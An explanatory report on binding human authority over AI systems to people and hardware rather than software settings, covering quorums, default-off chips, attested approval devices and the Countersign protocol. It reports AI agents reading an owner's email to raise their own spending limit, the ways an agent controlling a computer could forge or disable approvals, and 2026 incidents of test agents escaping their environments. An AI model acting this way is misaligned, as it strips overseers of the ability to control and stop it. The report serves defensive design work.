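# Physically bound human authority over AI systems and software access controls: what a hardware-enforced override would require

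## What it means to bind authority to a person and a device

Authority over an AI system is the power to start, change or stop it. Most organisations keep that power in software, where accounts, roles and settings determine whose commands take effect. An older arrangement, used in bank vaults and missile launch rooms, requires a person to be physically present with a key, and the equipment will not work without it. Some engineers and policy researchers now propose this arrangement for the most consequential decisions about AI.

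A large training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, occupies a cluster of thousands of specialised chips in a data centre. An engineer can stop the run from an administration console, a web page for managing the cluster, by changing the job's status from "running" to "stopped". The console checks that the engineer's role allows the change, and a scheduling program then instructs the chips to halt. Alternatively, two people can walk to a device in the data centre and each use a key. The device is wired directly to hardware on which the chips depend, and it halts them without using the scheduling program.

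In normal operation the console is the better tool, because it is quicker and nobody has to leave a desk. The keyed device matters once someone has tampered with the software or the AI system has access to it. Anybody who can use the engineer's account, edit the table of roles or modify the scheduler can restart the run, or leave it running while the page shows "stopped". None of that access can override the keyed device, provided that no software route bypasses it.

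With either method, the technical step is the easy part. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, a plan for a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches human abilities, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) judges that pausing a single run is technically simple and that the delay would come from obtaining the right permissions. The plan therefore names one point of contact who can pause a run at the request of any member of the technical staff, and it keeps that person away from the model so that the model cannot persuade them not to. For security, the data centre would have no outside network connection, which rules out a remote shutdown device. Even an order from the President would have to go through the designated person.

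### Two kinds of authority and three kinds of override

Procedural access control consists of accounts, roles, approval rules and settings that software stores and enforces. Authority is physically bound when nobody can use it without a physical act by a person or a key inside a physical device. The written rule may be the same in both cases, such as a requirement that two senior people approve, but under procedural control it holds only as long as nobody alters the program that enforces it. It therefore helps to identify the effective authority, meaning everyone and everything able to bring about a decision. A console may list three approvers, but the effective authority also includes the database administrators, the programmers who maintain the scheduler, and any AI agent that works with their passwords.

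Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point in 2026, points out that US policy requires that commanders be able to exercise judgment over autonomous weapons but supplies no mechanism to ensure that they do so before the weapon acts. He wants the check to sit outside the AI system, at the point of action, because an adversary who shapes a model's inputs can often change what the model treats as permitted. In an intrusion disclosed in 2025, for example, attackers tricked a model into doing most of the work of attacking roughly thirty organisations by presenting it as an authorised defensive exercise. He argues that a hardware element outside the system's control would strengthen the check further. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) reaches a similar view from the side of the human operator. It argues that having a person somewhere in the chain does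 not by itself preserve human authority, and that one condition for real authority is that a model's output cannot directly trigger a consequential action. Both works argue for what should be required, and Oktenli reports no tests of a system that meets the requirement.

An override is a human decision that stops an AI system, permits it to continue, or changes its rules, regardless of the system's own software. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities in AI safety, uses "override" only for procedures that replace a harmful system or output with a safe one, and treats off-switches separately. The wider sense is more useful here because stopping a system, permitting it to continue and changing its rules all raise the same question of who can enforce the decision.

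These three powers need different safeguards, though. A needless stop wastes time and money, but failing to stop may do far more harm, so there is a case for letting many people order one. With permissions, the greater danger lies in wrongly granting one. The power to change the rules is the greatest of the three, since anyone who can edit the list of authorised people can give themselves the other two. Hastings-Woodhouse grades the decisions in roughly this way. Junior technical staff could start a pause, increasingly senior people would have to approve a longer one, and a board would have the final word on resuming. Giving the model access to more systems, data or computing power would require a supermajority of that board. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that an insider could use the power to pause for sabotage, and accepts some of that risk in exchange for speed.

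### Keys, signatures and the devices that hold them

Most designs for physically bound authority rely on a pair of mathematically related numbers. The owner keeps one, the private key, secret and can give the other, the public key, to anyone. A signature is a code that the owner computes from a message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed that message, and the check fails if even one character has changed.

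Signatures have limits that matter for an off-switch. The *Glossary* in the digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) notes that signatures do not protect against replay. An attacker who records a signed message reading "continue the run" could send it again next week. Designers therefore put a nonce, a number that never repeats, into each request so that an old approval cannot be reused for a new request. The system checking the signature also needs a reason to trust the public key it uses. NIST calls a key a trust anchor if it is trusted because it was built into the hardware or software, or delivered by a separate secure route. Anyone who can replace the trust anchor with their own key has taken over the authority without stealing the original private key.

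Private keys can be stored in a hardware security module (HSM), which NIST's *Hardware Security Module (HSM)* defines as a physical computing device that safeguards keys and performs cryptographic operations itself. An intruder on a computer connected to an HSM may be able to request signatures while the intrusion lasts, but cannot copy the key and use it elsewhere.

Attestation is signed evidence from a device about which key it holds and which software it runs. Without it, a service that receives a public key cannot tell whether the matching private key is inside a phone's secure chip or in a file on a laptop that an AI agent controls. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026), in *I-HITL*, a mathematical study of human approval for AI agents, prove that a trusted device can guarantee that a human approved only if it can also attest that it generated the key.

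### The chain from a person to a chip

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory has one cluster of 10,000 AI chips and five key-holders, each with a separate approval device. The cluster may run only with a current permission, and each permission lasts a day.

| Part | What it contributes | At the laboratory | One way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Understands the request and decides | One of the five key-holders | Approves without reading |
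| Approval device | Shows the request on a trusted display, where other software cannot show a false one, and takes the approval | A separate unit with its own screen and button | Displays one request and signs another |
| Key | Turns the approval into a signature | A private key inside each device | A thief finds a forgotten backup copy |
| Quorum | Requires any k of n key-holders to act together | Two of five to stop a run, three to permit one, four to change the rules | Holders lend each other their devices |
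| Enforcement point | Physically allows or blocks the operation | Hardware without which the chips cannot compute | A second route to the chips leads around it |
| Response to missing authorization | Determines whether silence means "stop" or "carry on" | The run ends when the day's permission expires | Someone adds an automatic extension for weekends |

The last row probably does more than any other to determine how the laboratory behaves in a crisis. A default-off design stops when authorization is missing, so no stop signal has to arrive. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building the check into the chips themselves and argues that only a default-off design would work for stolen chips, because there is no reliable way to send "off" to hardware in an unknown place, behind shielding and without an internet connection. Oktenli also arrives at default-off, because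 a machine that acts unless someone objects will often have finished before anyone can object. The drawback is that a broken network or a lost key also stops legitimate work. Petrie would reduce this problem with permissions that last for days and backup copies of the keys in several locations. Both measures help attackers, because longer permissions let the hardware run longer without new authorization and each backup key is another thing to guard.

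A chain of this sort is only as secure as its weakest link, because an attacker can choose which link to attack. Breckenridge and colleagues tested a digital wallet for AI agents in which a human had to approve any increase in the agent's spending limit. The approval ran through a remote server that the agent did not control, but the server sent its one-time passcode by email, and in the test the agent could read the owner's email. Nine of ten AI models, with no attacker prompting them, fetched the passcode and raised their own limit in at least one of twenty runs.

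Just as one weak part can allow a false permission, one failure can prevent a stop, such as a flat battery in an approval device or a key-holder being on a plane. Adding parts to make forgery harder can therefore make stopping less reliable. A default-off design, in which the system runs only while it has a current permission, removes much of this conflict because most failures then lead to a halt, though only when that permission expires.

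### Degrees of binding

Designs differ in how far along this chain the binding reaches. The weakest binding is a password-protected setting. At the laboratory, this would be the console with its "running" and "stopped" settings, and authority would belong to whoever has the password, including a program that has found it in a file. The approval prompts in much of today's software for running AI agents are no more secure when the agent can access their settings. Breckenridge and colleagues point out that an agent with write access to a prompt's configuration files could switch the prompt off.

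Many organisations would respond by putting the same setting behind a hardware-key login. A key-holder arrives at nine, plugs a small security key into a laptop and touches it. The touch establishes what NIST calls authentication intent, which makes it harder for malicious software to log in unnoticed. The login starts a session, and under NIST's rules the user's software continues it by presenting a secret to the service. At eleven, the console receives a command to permit another day of training and accepts it because it carries the right session secret. The security key may be in a drawer by then, and the command may have come from the key-holder, from malware in the browser, or from an AI agent that the key-holder left in charge of the browser. According to NIST's *B.6 Session Management*, the ability to hijack a session is as damaging as a failure of the login itself.

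A hardware-key login is still procedural access control, because the hardware protects the login rather than the decision. A service can ask for a fresh touch before a sensitive change, which shortens the time in which an open session could be misused, but an ordinary login touch confirms that someone wants to be logged in and leaves no signed record of what they agreed to. It also does not restrain administrators, who can change the stored setting without going through the login page. A security key is worth having as protection against stolen passwords, but it should not be counted as an override.

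Requiring a separate signature for each action extends the binding to each decision. Countersign, a prototype by Breckenridge and colleagues, does this with ordinary phones. Their model has a person, a trusted device, a service that carries out the action, and a platform, which is the computer that runs the agent and which they assume the agent fully controls. The person reads the request on the phone and approves it with a button or a fingerprint, the phone signs that particular request, and the service checks the signature before it acts. An agent that controls the laptop can request another day on 10,000 chips, but it cannot produce the approval.

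Software still does the checking, so the protection depends on the service being uncompromised and executing exactly the approved action. At the laboratory, an administrator who edited the service to skip the check, or added their own public key to its list, would need neither the phone nor the key-holder. The authority is physically bound with respect to the agent on the laptop, but only procedures constrain the service's administrators. Whether that is enough depends on whom the laboratory is worried about, which should include any AI agent that maintains the service's code.

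The binding is tightest when the hardware that runs the computation also checks the signature. In Petrie's proposal, circuits spread across each chip verify a signed licence and block essential operations when it expires. The public key is built into the circuit during manufacture, so the laboratory's administrators could not use their passwords to replace it. Only the holders of the private keys, the companies that design and make the chips, and attackers with the equipment to alter the circuits would have effective authority. The design has only been proposed on paper, and the case for some of its protection against physical attack relies on estimates of how hard the circuits would be to alter.

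Even a chip of this kind checks a key, not whether a person used it. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a scheme in which AI agents hold their own hardware-bound keys, and it treats proof that a human is present as a separate problem. If the laboratory let a server sign each day's licence automatically, all 10,000 chips would still enforce the licence, even though no person had decided to issue it.

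## How authority held in software settings works, and who can change it

Suppose the laboratory with 10,000 chips has no key-holders and keeps all its authority in the console. Its written rule requires two of three senior people to agree before the cluster's permissions change, with one requesting the change and another approving it. How well that rule holds depends on a few stored records and on who can edit them.

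### One change, from request to log entry

The head of training, one of the three, wants to expand a run from 6,000 chips to all 10,000. She enters the new limit in the console. The console creates a request recording the old limit, the new limit, the time and her account name, but does not yet change anything on the cluster.

Next, a program, here called the approval service, checks her role. It looks up her account in one table and finds the role "run approver". It then looks up that role in a second table, which shows that run approvers may raise a chip limit, so the request goes forward. The service would have rejected the same request from a junior engineer at this step.

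The service now holds the request and notifies the other two approvers. One of them logs in, reads the two numbers and clicks "approve". The service checks that this account is also on the approver list and is not the one that made the request, because approvers may not approve their own requests.

The decision takes effect at deployment. The approval service writes the figure 10,000 into a settings file. The scheduler, the program that distributes work to the chips, reads that file every minute and starts using the other 4,000 chips. It has no record of the two approvals, so it would also start the chips if somebody typed 10,000 into the file by hand.

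Finally, the service logs both account names, both limits and the times. The process may take five minutes, most of it spent waiting for the second approver to look at a phone.

### Roles, second approvers and emergency accounts

The two tables in the role check are an example of role-based access control, in which permissions belong to a job and go to whoever holds it. When an approver leaves, an administrator deletes one entry instead of searching dozens of systems for that person's permissions. Organisations usually combine this with least privilege, the principle that a role should include only the permissions its work requires. xAI (2026) lists role-based access controls among the protections for its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, and says it reviews access regularly. The reviews matter because people tend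 to keep old permissions when they change teams.

Two-party approval means that no single account can complete a sensitive action. It guards against a mistake, a stolen password or one dishonest employee. If it were applied to model weights, nobody could copy them out of storage until a second person agreed. The protection is weaker if the second person approves by habit, and it disappears if one person controls both accounts.

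Separation of duties divides power between different jobs. At the laboratory, the people who approve runs should not also maintain the approver list, and neither group should write the code of the approval service. This stops one person from granting themselves a permission, using it and hiding the evidence. Involving more groups makes abuse harder if a change needs action from all of them, but it adds routes to abuse if any one group can make the change on its own.

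Most organisations also have an emergency account, often called a break-glass account, designed to skip the role check and the second approver. They use it when the normal steps are unavailable, such as when the approvers are asleep or the approval service has crashed. The password might be in a sealed envelope or a digital vault, and using it sets off an alarm and leads to an investigation.

An emergency account that could only lower the chip limit would carry little risk, since misusing it could at most stop legitimate work. But the laboratory would also need an account that can repair a broken approval service, and that account could also change what the service permits. Everyone who can open that envelope therefore has a way to carry out all three kinds of override.

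### Counting the effective authority

At the laboratory, many others besides the three approvers have effective authority over the chip limit. Twelve administrators can edit the approver list. Forty engineers and some AI agents can merge code into the approval service, which means adding their changes to the version the laboratory runs.

| Group | Number | Route to the decision | Fewest people needed without reviews | Fewest people needed with reviews |
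|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named approvers | 3 | Request and approve a change, as the rule intends | 2 | 2 |
| Administrators | 12 | Add accounts to the approver list | 1 | 2 |
| Engineers | 40 | Change the code that checks approvals | 1 | 2 |
| AI agents | One or more accounts | Change the same code | None, if an agent acts unprompted | One if a person must review, none if another agent may |

If the groups don't overlap, 55 people (3 + 12 + 40) have a way to make a decision that the written rule gives to three. That total doesn't include the agents, the holders of the emergency password, or whoever runs the computers that host the approval service.

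An administrator or an engineer could bypass the approval rule in a few steps without changing its wording. The administrator could add two spare accounts to the list of authorized accounts, make the request from one, approve it from the other and delete both. The log would show a request and an approval by two accounts that were on the list at the time. The engineer could alter the part of the service that counts approvals so that one is enough.

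The obvious remedy is for the laboratory to require a second administrator's agreement to any edit of the approver list, and a second engineer's agreement to any change in the code. Nobody could then change the chip limit alone, but each of the 55 people could still do so with one partner from the same group. The three approvers form three pairs. The twelve administrators form 66 and the forty engineers 780, so 846 pairs of people could change the limit without involving any approver.

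Few of those pairs would ever conspire, but a harmful line can also get through if a tired reviewer misses it in a long change or a thief uses a reviewer's password. The review requirement is also a setting in the system that manages the code, and that system's administrators can usually switch it off or exempt an account. Requiring review of their changes too would add another step, but somebody has to be able to administer the last system in the chain.

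This count arguably overstates authority, because it includes remote possibilities. An engineer who sabotaged the approval service would probably lose their job, and colleagues could restore the old code within minutes. That is enough protection for most business decisions, but it is much less reassuring when the harm is irreversible, for instance when someone has used a brief change in permissions to copy a model's weights to a computer outside the company.

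The laboratory can also use this count to decide where to reduce access. If it moved the approval service's code into a separate store with four maintainers and cut the number of administrators from twelve to four, the number of people with a path would fall from 55 to 11. That would probably achieve more than adding a fourth approver, and it requires no new hardware.

### Why AI agents belong in the count

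A few years ago the laboratory could have left programs out of this calculation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, the company's Claude models had written more than 80% of the lines of code it merged into production, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is Anthropic's own measurement of its own product and counts only the lines it can attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because the attribution has gaps and some of the remaining lines were not written by hand either.

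The 80% figure does not measure how much authority agents hold, because writing code does not give an agent the right to merge it, and Anthropic describes engineers as directing and reviewing Claude's work. But it does affect how effective human review is. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and the company reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. If the laboratory worked the same way, an agent would have written roughly four of every five new lines in the approval service, and the engineer approving them would have far more to read than before.

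Anthropic has responded by having an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes before they merge. The company examined past incidents on its claude.ai service and found that reviewing every change this way would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them. That is useful, particularly since good engineers had missed those bugs. But the bugs were accidental, and deliberate ones might be harder to spot. The review may also lack independence when the same model, or a closely related one, writes the code and reviews it. An input that misleads the writer may also mislead the reviewer, in which case the change has effectively been approved by one party instead of two.

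Software controls can fail even when a person makes the final decision. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company began producing reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which its models train, faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, and a person had to decide on each. By spring 2026 the system was under strain, and in some cases reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training. In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems. These reviews covered training tasks rather than access rights, but they depended on the same combination of automated checks and overloaded people.

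When the laboratory counts its agents, it makes more sense to count accounts with merge rights than running copies, because one account may start a hundred copies in the morning and none in the afternoon. The laboratory should then add everyone who can tell those agents what to do. Suppose all 200 of its employees can assign tasks to a coding agent that can merge its own work. An employee in the finance department, who has no merge rights, could then ask the agent to change the approval service. Unless something else blocks such requests, 200 people have a path to changing that service.

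### The edits to Grok's prompt

The clearest public example of someone bypassing a review comes from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and involved a system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. Anyone who can edit the prompt can alter the chatbot's behaviour for all its users at once, without retraining the model. xAI (2025) lists system prompts among its safeguards in a risk management framework dated three months after the incident. The company uses them to instruct its models to refuse certain requests and not to deceive users, so editing a system prompt amounts to changing those rules.

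On May 14, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on the social network X, even when users had asked about something unrelated. xAI posted an explanation the next day, which VentureBeat reproduced in full. The company said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorization, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. It also said the edit had circumvented its existing code review process for prompt changes. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI reversed the change.

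An earlier change to Grok's prompt, in February 2025, had not gone through approval either, according to xAI's Igor Babuschkin (Engadget, *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*).

After the May incident, xAI announced three measures. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to prevent employees from modifying the prompt without review. And it would have a team on duty around the clock to deal with bad answers that automated systems missed.

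xAI did not identify the person responsible or explain how the edit got past the review. Grok itself told users that a "rogue employee" had done it, but a chatbot's remarks about its own company are not evidence. The most likely explanation is that at least one account could write to the live prompt by a route that did not include the review. In that case the company had a rule about who could change the prompt and a longer, unwritten list of people who actually could, much like the laboratory.

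Of the three measures, only the additional checks could prevent a repetition. The monitoring team can shorten the time a bad prompt stays in use. Publishing the prompt on GitHub lets outsiders notice a bad edit, but only if the published text matches the one Grok is running, which readers cannot independently confirm. The additional checks may well have closed the route used in May, but they are still software, and xAI did not disclose in its statement who can change them.

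### What developers changed in 2026

Two sets of incidents in the summer of 2026 led AI developers to describe their internal controls in more detail. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating got out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites this incident as the reason not to rely on isolation alone. On July 30, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment, which belonged to an outside company, and left the connection open.

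In the second set of cases, the control was never in place, and the people relying on it did not know. Settings can therefore fail without an insider changing them. Anthropic concluded that it had largely depended on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation and to run a monitor that can end the exercise.

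Much of Anthropic's work on its own systems had begun in April. The company cut the number of human and program accounts with standing access to the systems where it keeps model weights and customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, and it automatically reviews changes to infrastructure code before they merge. OpenAI also reduced standing privileges, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported in August.

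Standing access is permission that an account has all the time, even when its owner doesn't need it. If the laboratory's twelve administrators had to request an hour's access whenever they wanted to edit the approver list, perhaps one of them would have it at a time, and a password stolen from a random administrator would usually be useless to the thief. All twelve could still request access, and whoever grants the requests would also have to be counted. Anthropic does not give the number of accounts before or after its reductions, or specify in that post whether the remaining users need a second person's approval to reach the weights. Without those details, an outsider cannot repeat the laboratory's calculation for Anthropic.

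OpenAI has put more emphasis on noticing trouble and pausing. Under the system that Help Net Security describes, automated investigators examine suspicious activity, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, OpenAI expects the responsible teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing when in doubt resembles a default-off design, except that people have to carry out the pause. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, guidelines that OpenAI published in September go further and recommend alerts that reach an on-call person and can pause a training run automatically.

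Who can lift a pause matters as much as who can impose one. In a post about models that work for long periods, OpenAI explains that a monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm was false. This is convenient, and most alarms may well be false, but the person who wanted the work done also decides whether to heed the warning, so there is no separation of duties at that point. At the laboratory, lifting a pause in a large training run should probably require someone other than the head of training.

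Some of the changes concern records and reviews. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that aviation and nuclear power use, as an aspiration. It also recommends keeping transcripts of agents' activity in write-once storage, where nobody can later edit them. By November 2026, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could advance from research to internal use, or from internal use to release, with possible further review by its Safety Advisory Group and oversight by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

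As far as the companies describe them, these measures either reduce the number of accounts with access or make misuse easier to notice, and both are worth having. Write-once storage addresses a gap in the laboratory's design, where an administrator who can edit the approver list may also be able to edit the log. But enforcement still depends on software that employees and agents maintain, and outsiders have little information about how many of them there are.

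### What software control does better

The events of 2026 also show why no developer would want to give up software control. Software can stop a dangerous evaluation while harmless ones in the same cluster keep running, which a switch that cuts off the whole cluster cannot do. When OpenAI tightened its security, it first paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever the work could execute code or use tools capable of reaching the internet. It then restored a narrower, more secure way of running code and assessed workloads one at a time. In August OpenAI reported that some training and evaluation of its Astra models met the new standard, but that a significant number of workloads would stay paused until it moved them to safer environments.

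xAI makes a similar distinction in its 2025 framework. If allowing a system to run would unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a catastrophe, the company may shut it down completely, but only until it has developed a more targeted response.

Software can also act before a person has noticed anything. Since its July report, Anthropic has deployed a classifier, a program that sorts activity into permitted and suspicious, to watch for models probing or escaping a test environment. It blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Two key-holders who had to walk to a device would arrive much too late to block the action.

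Revocation is just as quick. An administrator who learns of a stolen password can disable the account everywhere within seconds, and can restore it as easily if the report was wrong. Software also records ordinary use in more detail than a mechanical switch can. Investigators can see which account changed which value and when, and can compare thousands of changes to find an odd one. The log identifies only the account, so it does not show who was at the keyboard.

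Changing a software setting costs almost nothing, but monitoring what happens afterwards can be expensive. OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the model activity it covers, according to Help Net Security. Moving research to the new security standard also caused significant delays. Even so, a laboratory may change hundreds of settings in a day, and it could not bring key-holders together for each one. If it wants to require a physical act, it will have to reserve that for a few decisions, such as starting its largest runs or changing the list of people who may approve them.

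## Tying an approval to a person who is present

If the laboratory reserves physical approval for a few decisions, it needs a way to tell a person's approval from an imitation. A signature from an approval device can provide one, but it often proves less than the people relying on it assume.

### Touch, identity and consent

An approval could prove that somebody touched a device, that a particular person did, or that this person saw the request and accepted it. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the standard that lets websites work with security keys, has a separate term for each. User presence requires only a simple act, typically a touch. User verification adds a PIN, a fingerprint or something similar, so the device can tell one user from another. User consent means the user agrees to the request, which W3C says includes reading and understanding the prompt.

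CTAP, the protocol that computers use to communicate with security keys, has one yes-or-no value for user presence and one for user verification, but none for consent (FIDO Alliance, 2026). No key could reliably report consent, because it cannot detect whether the person has read what they are approving.

Presence and verification also have limits. A contactless key without a button treats being placed on a reader as evidence of presence, and CTAP lets it rely on that evidence for up to two minutes. Users often verify themselves by typing a PIN on the computer, which passes it to the key, so an agent controlling the computer could record the PIN. (Someone would still have to touch the key, because a PIN typed this way does not normally count as presence.) W3C warns that verification may not distinguish between people who share a device, since several can enrol fingerprints or learn the same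 PIN.

At the laboratory, proof of presence would stop an agent from approving its own request while the key is in a drawer. Proof of verification would also stop a visitor who picked up the key. Neither would stop a key-holder from approving 10,000 chips when she thought she was logging in to her email. A device can at most add evidence that it displayed a particular request and that the right person then accepted it. No signature can show whether she understood the request, or whether somebody had bribed or threatened her.

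### Why a separate device is necessary

Most approval prompts reach the person through the same computer that the agent uses. Breckenridge and colleagues analyse the worst case, in which the agent fully controls that computer and all communication between the person and the service passes through it. The digital wallet was a milder case, since the agents needed only access to the owner's email to raise its spending limit by themselves.

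The paper sets two requirements for an approval procedure. It must be complete, so that the service accepts an honest person's approval when everyone follows the procedure. It must also be approval-binding, so that the service never accepts an approval for a request that the person did not see and approve. Theorem 4 of the paper shows that no procedure involving only a person, an agent-controlled computer and a service can meet both requirements.

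In the proof, the agent runs a program that imitates the person's side of the procedure. Whenever the service sends something to the person, the agent passes it to this program instead, makes the program produce an approval, and returns that to the service. The service receives exactly the messages that a real approval would have produced. A complete procedure has to accept those messages from a real person, so it also accepts them from the agent, even though the real person has seen nothing.

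In symbols, H is the human, P the platform (the computer that the agent controls) and S the service. After enrolment, S holds a verification key vk, and it accepts a proof π for a message m if Verify(vk, m, π) = 1. Approved(m) = 1 means that H received a request for m and agreed to it. A procedure is approval-binding if, for every message m* and proof π* that the agent can produce:

Verify(vk, m*, π*) = 1 implies Approved(m*) = 1

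With only H, P and S, the agent can defeat any complete procedure by producing an accepted proof for an unapproved message m* (Approved(m*) = 0).

The theorem assumes that the person and the service start without a shared secret. The laboratory could hand out secrets in person, but that would introduce a route outside the agent's control, which Breckenridge and colleagues count as a trusted entity. The secret would also stop being secret once a key-holder typed it into the agent's computer.

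Their remedy is to add a trusted entity T, usually a device, that can store a key and compute signatures. This makes a secure procedure possible without guaranteeing one, because the agent may still be able to interfere with the messages going to and from the device. On a confidential channel the agent cannot read messages, though it can insert its own. On an authentic channel it can read them but cannot alter or forge any. A secure channel is both confidential and authentic. According to Theorem 7, a complete and approval-binding procedure exists if and only if both of these conditions hold, where T→H stands for the channel from the device to the human, and so on:

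(i) T→H ∈ {confidential, secure} or H→T ∈ {authentic, secure}

(ii) S→T ∈ {confidential, secure} or T→S ∈ {authentic, secure}

Condition (i) requires that either the device can show the person something the agent cannot read, or the person can give the device input the agent cannot forge. Otherwise, the agent can pose as the person. Condition (ii) requires the same of the connection between the device and the service, and if it fails, the agent can pose as the device.

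These idealised results assume that signatures cannot be forged, that the agent cannot physically press a button, and that the service carries out exactly what the person approved. They also allow the agent to delay or discard any message. A procedure that meets both conditions therefore prevents false permissions but does not ensure that an order to stop arrives. An agent that controlled the laboratory's network could discard a properly signed stop order, though a default-off design would still end the run when the current permission expired.

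### One enrolment and one approval

The laboratory could meet both conditions by giving a key-holder an Android phone with Countersign, the prototype that Breckenridge and colleagues built. During enrolment, the approval service has to register the phone's public key without letting the agent substitute another.

The service sends the phone a random challenge. The phone's secure hardware generates a private key that it will not export, and the phone returns the public key with attestation evidence tied to the challenge. The service checks that the evidence traces back to Google's root key, the trust anchor for Android devices. It also checks that the private key is in secure hardware, that the genuine app created it, and that the owner must authenticate to use it. It uses a separate verdict from Google to check that the app and the operating system are unmodified. If every check passes, the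 service stores the public key. Even if the agent relayed all these messages, it could not have substituted its own key, because it has no genuine attestation for one.

None of this establishes whose phone it is. Breckenridge and colleagues assume the service already has this information, and suggest that a user could enrol from a session that began before the agent took control of the computer. It would probably be easier to enrol five key-holders' phones at a supervised meeting.

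On Wednesday morning the agent requests permission to continue a training run. The approval service creates a message such as "Permit training on 10,000 chips until 11:00 Thursday, request 4817" and sends it to the phone, where the app displays it. The key-holder reads the message and scans a fingerprint, and the phone signs the exact text on the screen. The phone sends the signature back through the agent's computer to the service, which checks it against the stored public key and the original message before extending the run.

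If the agent changed "Thursday" to "Friday" before the message reached the phone, the key-holder would see "Friday", and her signature would not match the service's message. Yesterday's signature would also fail, because it covers a different request number.

A device with a private screen but no trustworthy button can meet condition (i) another way. It displays the request with a fresh one-time code, and the person approves by typing the code into the ordinary computer. The code differs from an emailed passcode because the device accepts it only for that request and the agent cannot see it until the person has decided to use it.

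### How common devices compare

Breckenridge and colleagues assess a device's display, input and key. A display can be private as well as trusted, meaning the agent cannot read it. An input is trusted if software cannot operate it. The key should be both attested and "encumbered", their term for a key that even the owner cannot extract.

A guarantee is called weak if it holds only when the owner is honest, and strong if it also holds against an owner who wants to delegate approvals to the agent.

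| Approval method | Condition (i), person and device | Condition (ii), device and service | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code by email or text message | Fails | Fails | None |
| Authenticator app with six-digit codes | Fails | Fails | None |
| Duo, an app that asks for approval on a phone | Holds, on favourable assumptions | Fails, because the service cannot verify the key's origin | None |
| World app, which checks that users are unique humans | Fails, because software can imitate the tap on the screen | Holds if the service insists on attestation | None |
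| FIDO2 security key without a screen | Fails | Holds | None |
| Ledger hardware wallet, key derived from a recovery phrase | Holds | Holds if the owner is honest | Weak |
| Ledger hardware wallet with a purpose-built app | Holds | Holds | Strong |
| Wultra Talisman, a security key with a screen and keypad | Holds | Holds | Strong |
| Countersign on a phone | Holds if the operating system is intact | Holds | Strong |

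Emailed codes and authenticator apps fail for similar reasons. An authenticator app calculates its codes from a secret that the service normally shows as a QR code on the computer screen. An agent can read the secret there at enrolment and generate the same codes from then on. Even without the secret, an agent that obtains one code can use it for any request until it expires.

The security key, which follows a family of standards called FIDO2, is a closer case. It stores its key in secure hardware, it can prove where the key came from, and no program can press its button. But the button can only signal "yes", and the computer determines what is being approved. If an agent displayed "Log in to the calendar" while sending the key a request to permit 10,000 chips, the key-holder would touch the key to log in, and the service would receive a valid signature for the chips. The same button would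 be enough on a device that displayed the request on its own screen.

The two Ledger rows describe the same hardware. Hardware wallets hold cryptocurrency keys, and they usually give the owner a recovery phrase, a list of words that can recreate the key if the device is lost. This is useful for protecting savings, but a key-holder who is tired of approving requests could enter the phrase for an approval key into a program and let the agent approve everything. The service could not tell the agent's signatures from the key-holder's, and the key-holder could later blame the agent for an approval she gave herself. If nobody can extract the key, she may still approve requests without reading them, but she cannot plausibly claim that the agent did it.

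A strong rating describes what the hardware could support. Breckenridge and colleagues found no standard Ledger app that provides this guarantee, so someone would have to write one. Apart from Countersign, the only suitable devices they found were the Talisman and the Ledger models, which are standalone. Even with a strong guarantee, a key-holder could hand the device to a colleague to use, unless the device checks a fingerprint or face at every approval.

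### What Countersign depends on

A phone is a riskier approval device than a hardware wallet because it runs so much other software. Countersign is small, with about 800 lines of core code for the service and about 150 for each phone app, but its approval screen is only as reliable as the operating system that draws it. The phone's secure hardware can register that a fingerprint matched, but not what was on the screen at the time.

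On Android, Countersign prevents other apps from drawing over its approval screen and checks that its own window is unobscured. The secure hardware enforces the fingerprint or face check for every signature, and the attestation confirms this to the service. The app also requests a new verdict on the phone's integrity with each approval. But Android measures the system's integrity only when the phone starts, so if an attacker took over the core of the operating system later, the verdict would remain favourable until the next restart.

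An iPhone gives the service less evidence. Apple's attestation confirms that a genuine app is running on a genuine device, but does not show whether someone has jailbroken it by removing the operating system's restrictions. The attested key also cannot require a face or fingerprint check, so Countersign creates a second key that does and signs it with the first. The service has to trust the app's claim that the second key requires the check. Since Apple issues the attestation only once, a compromise after enrolment could go unnoticed.

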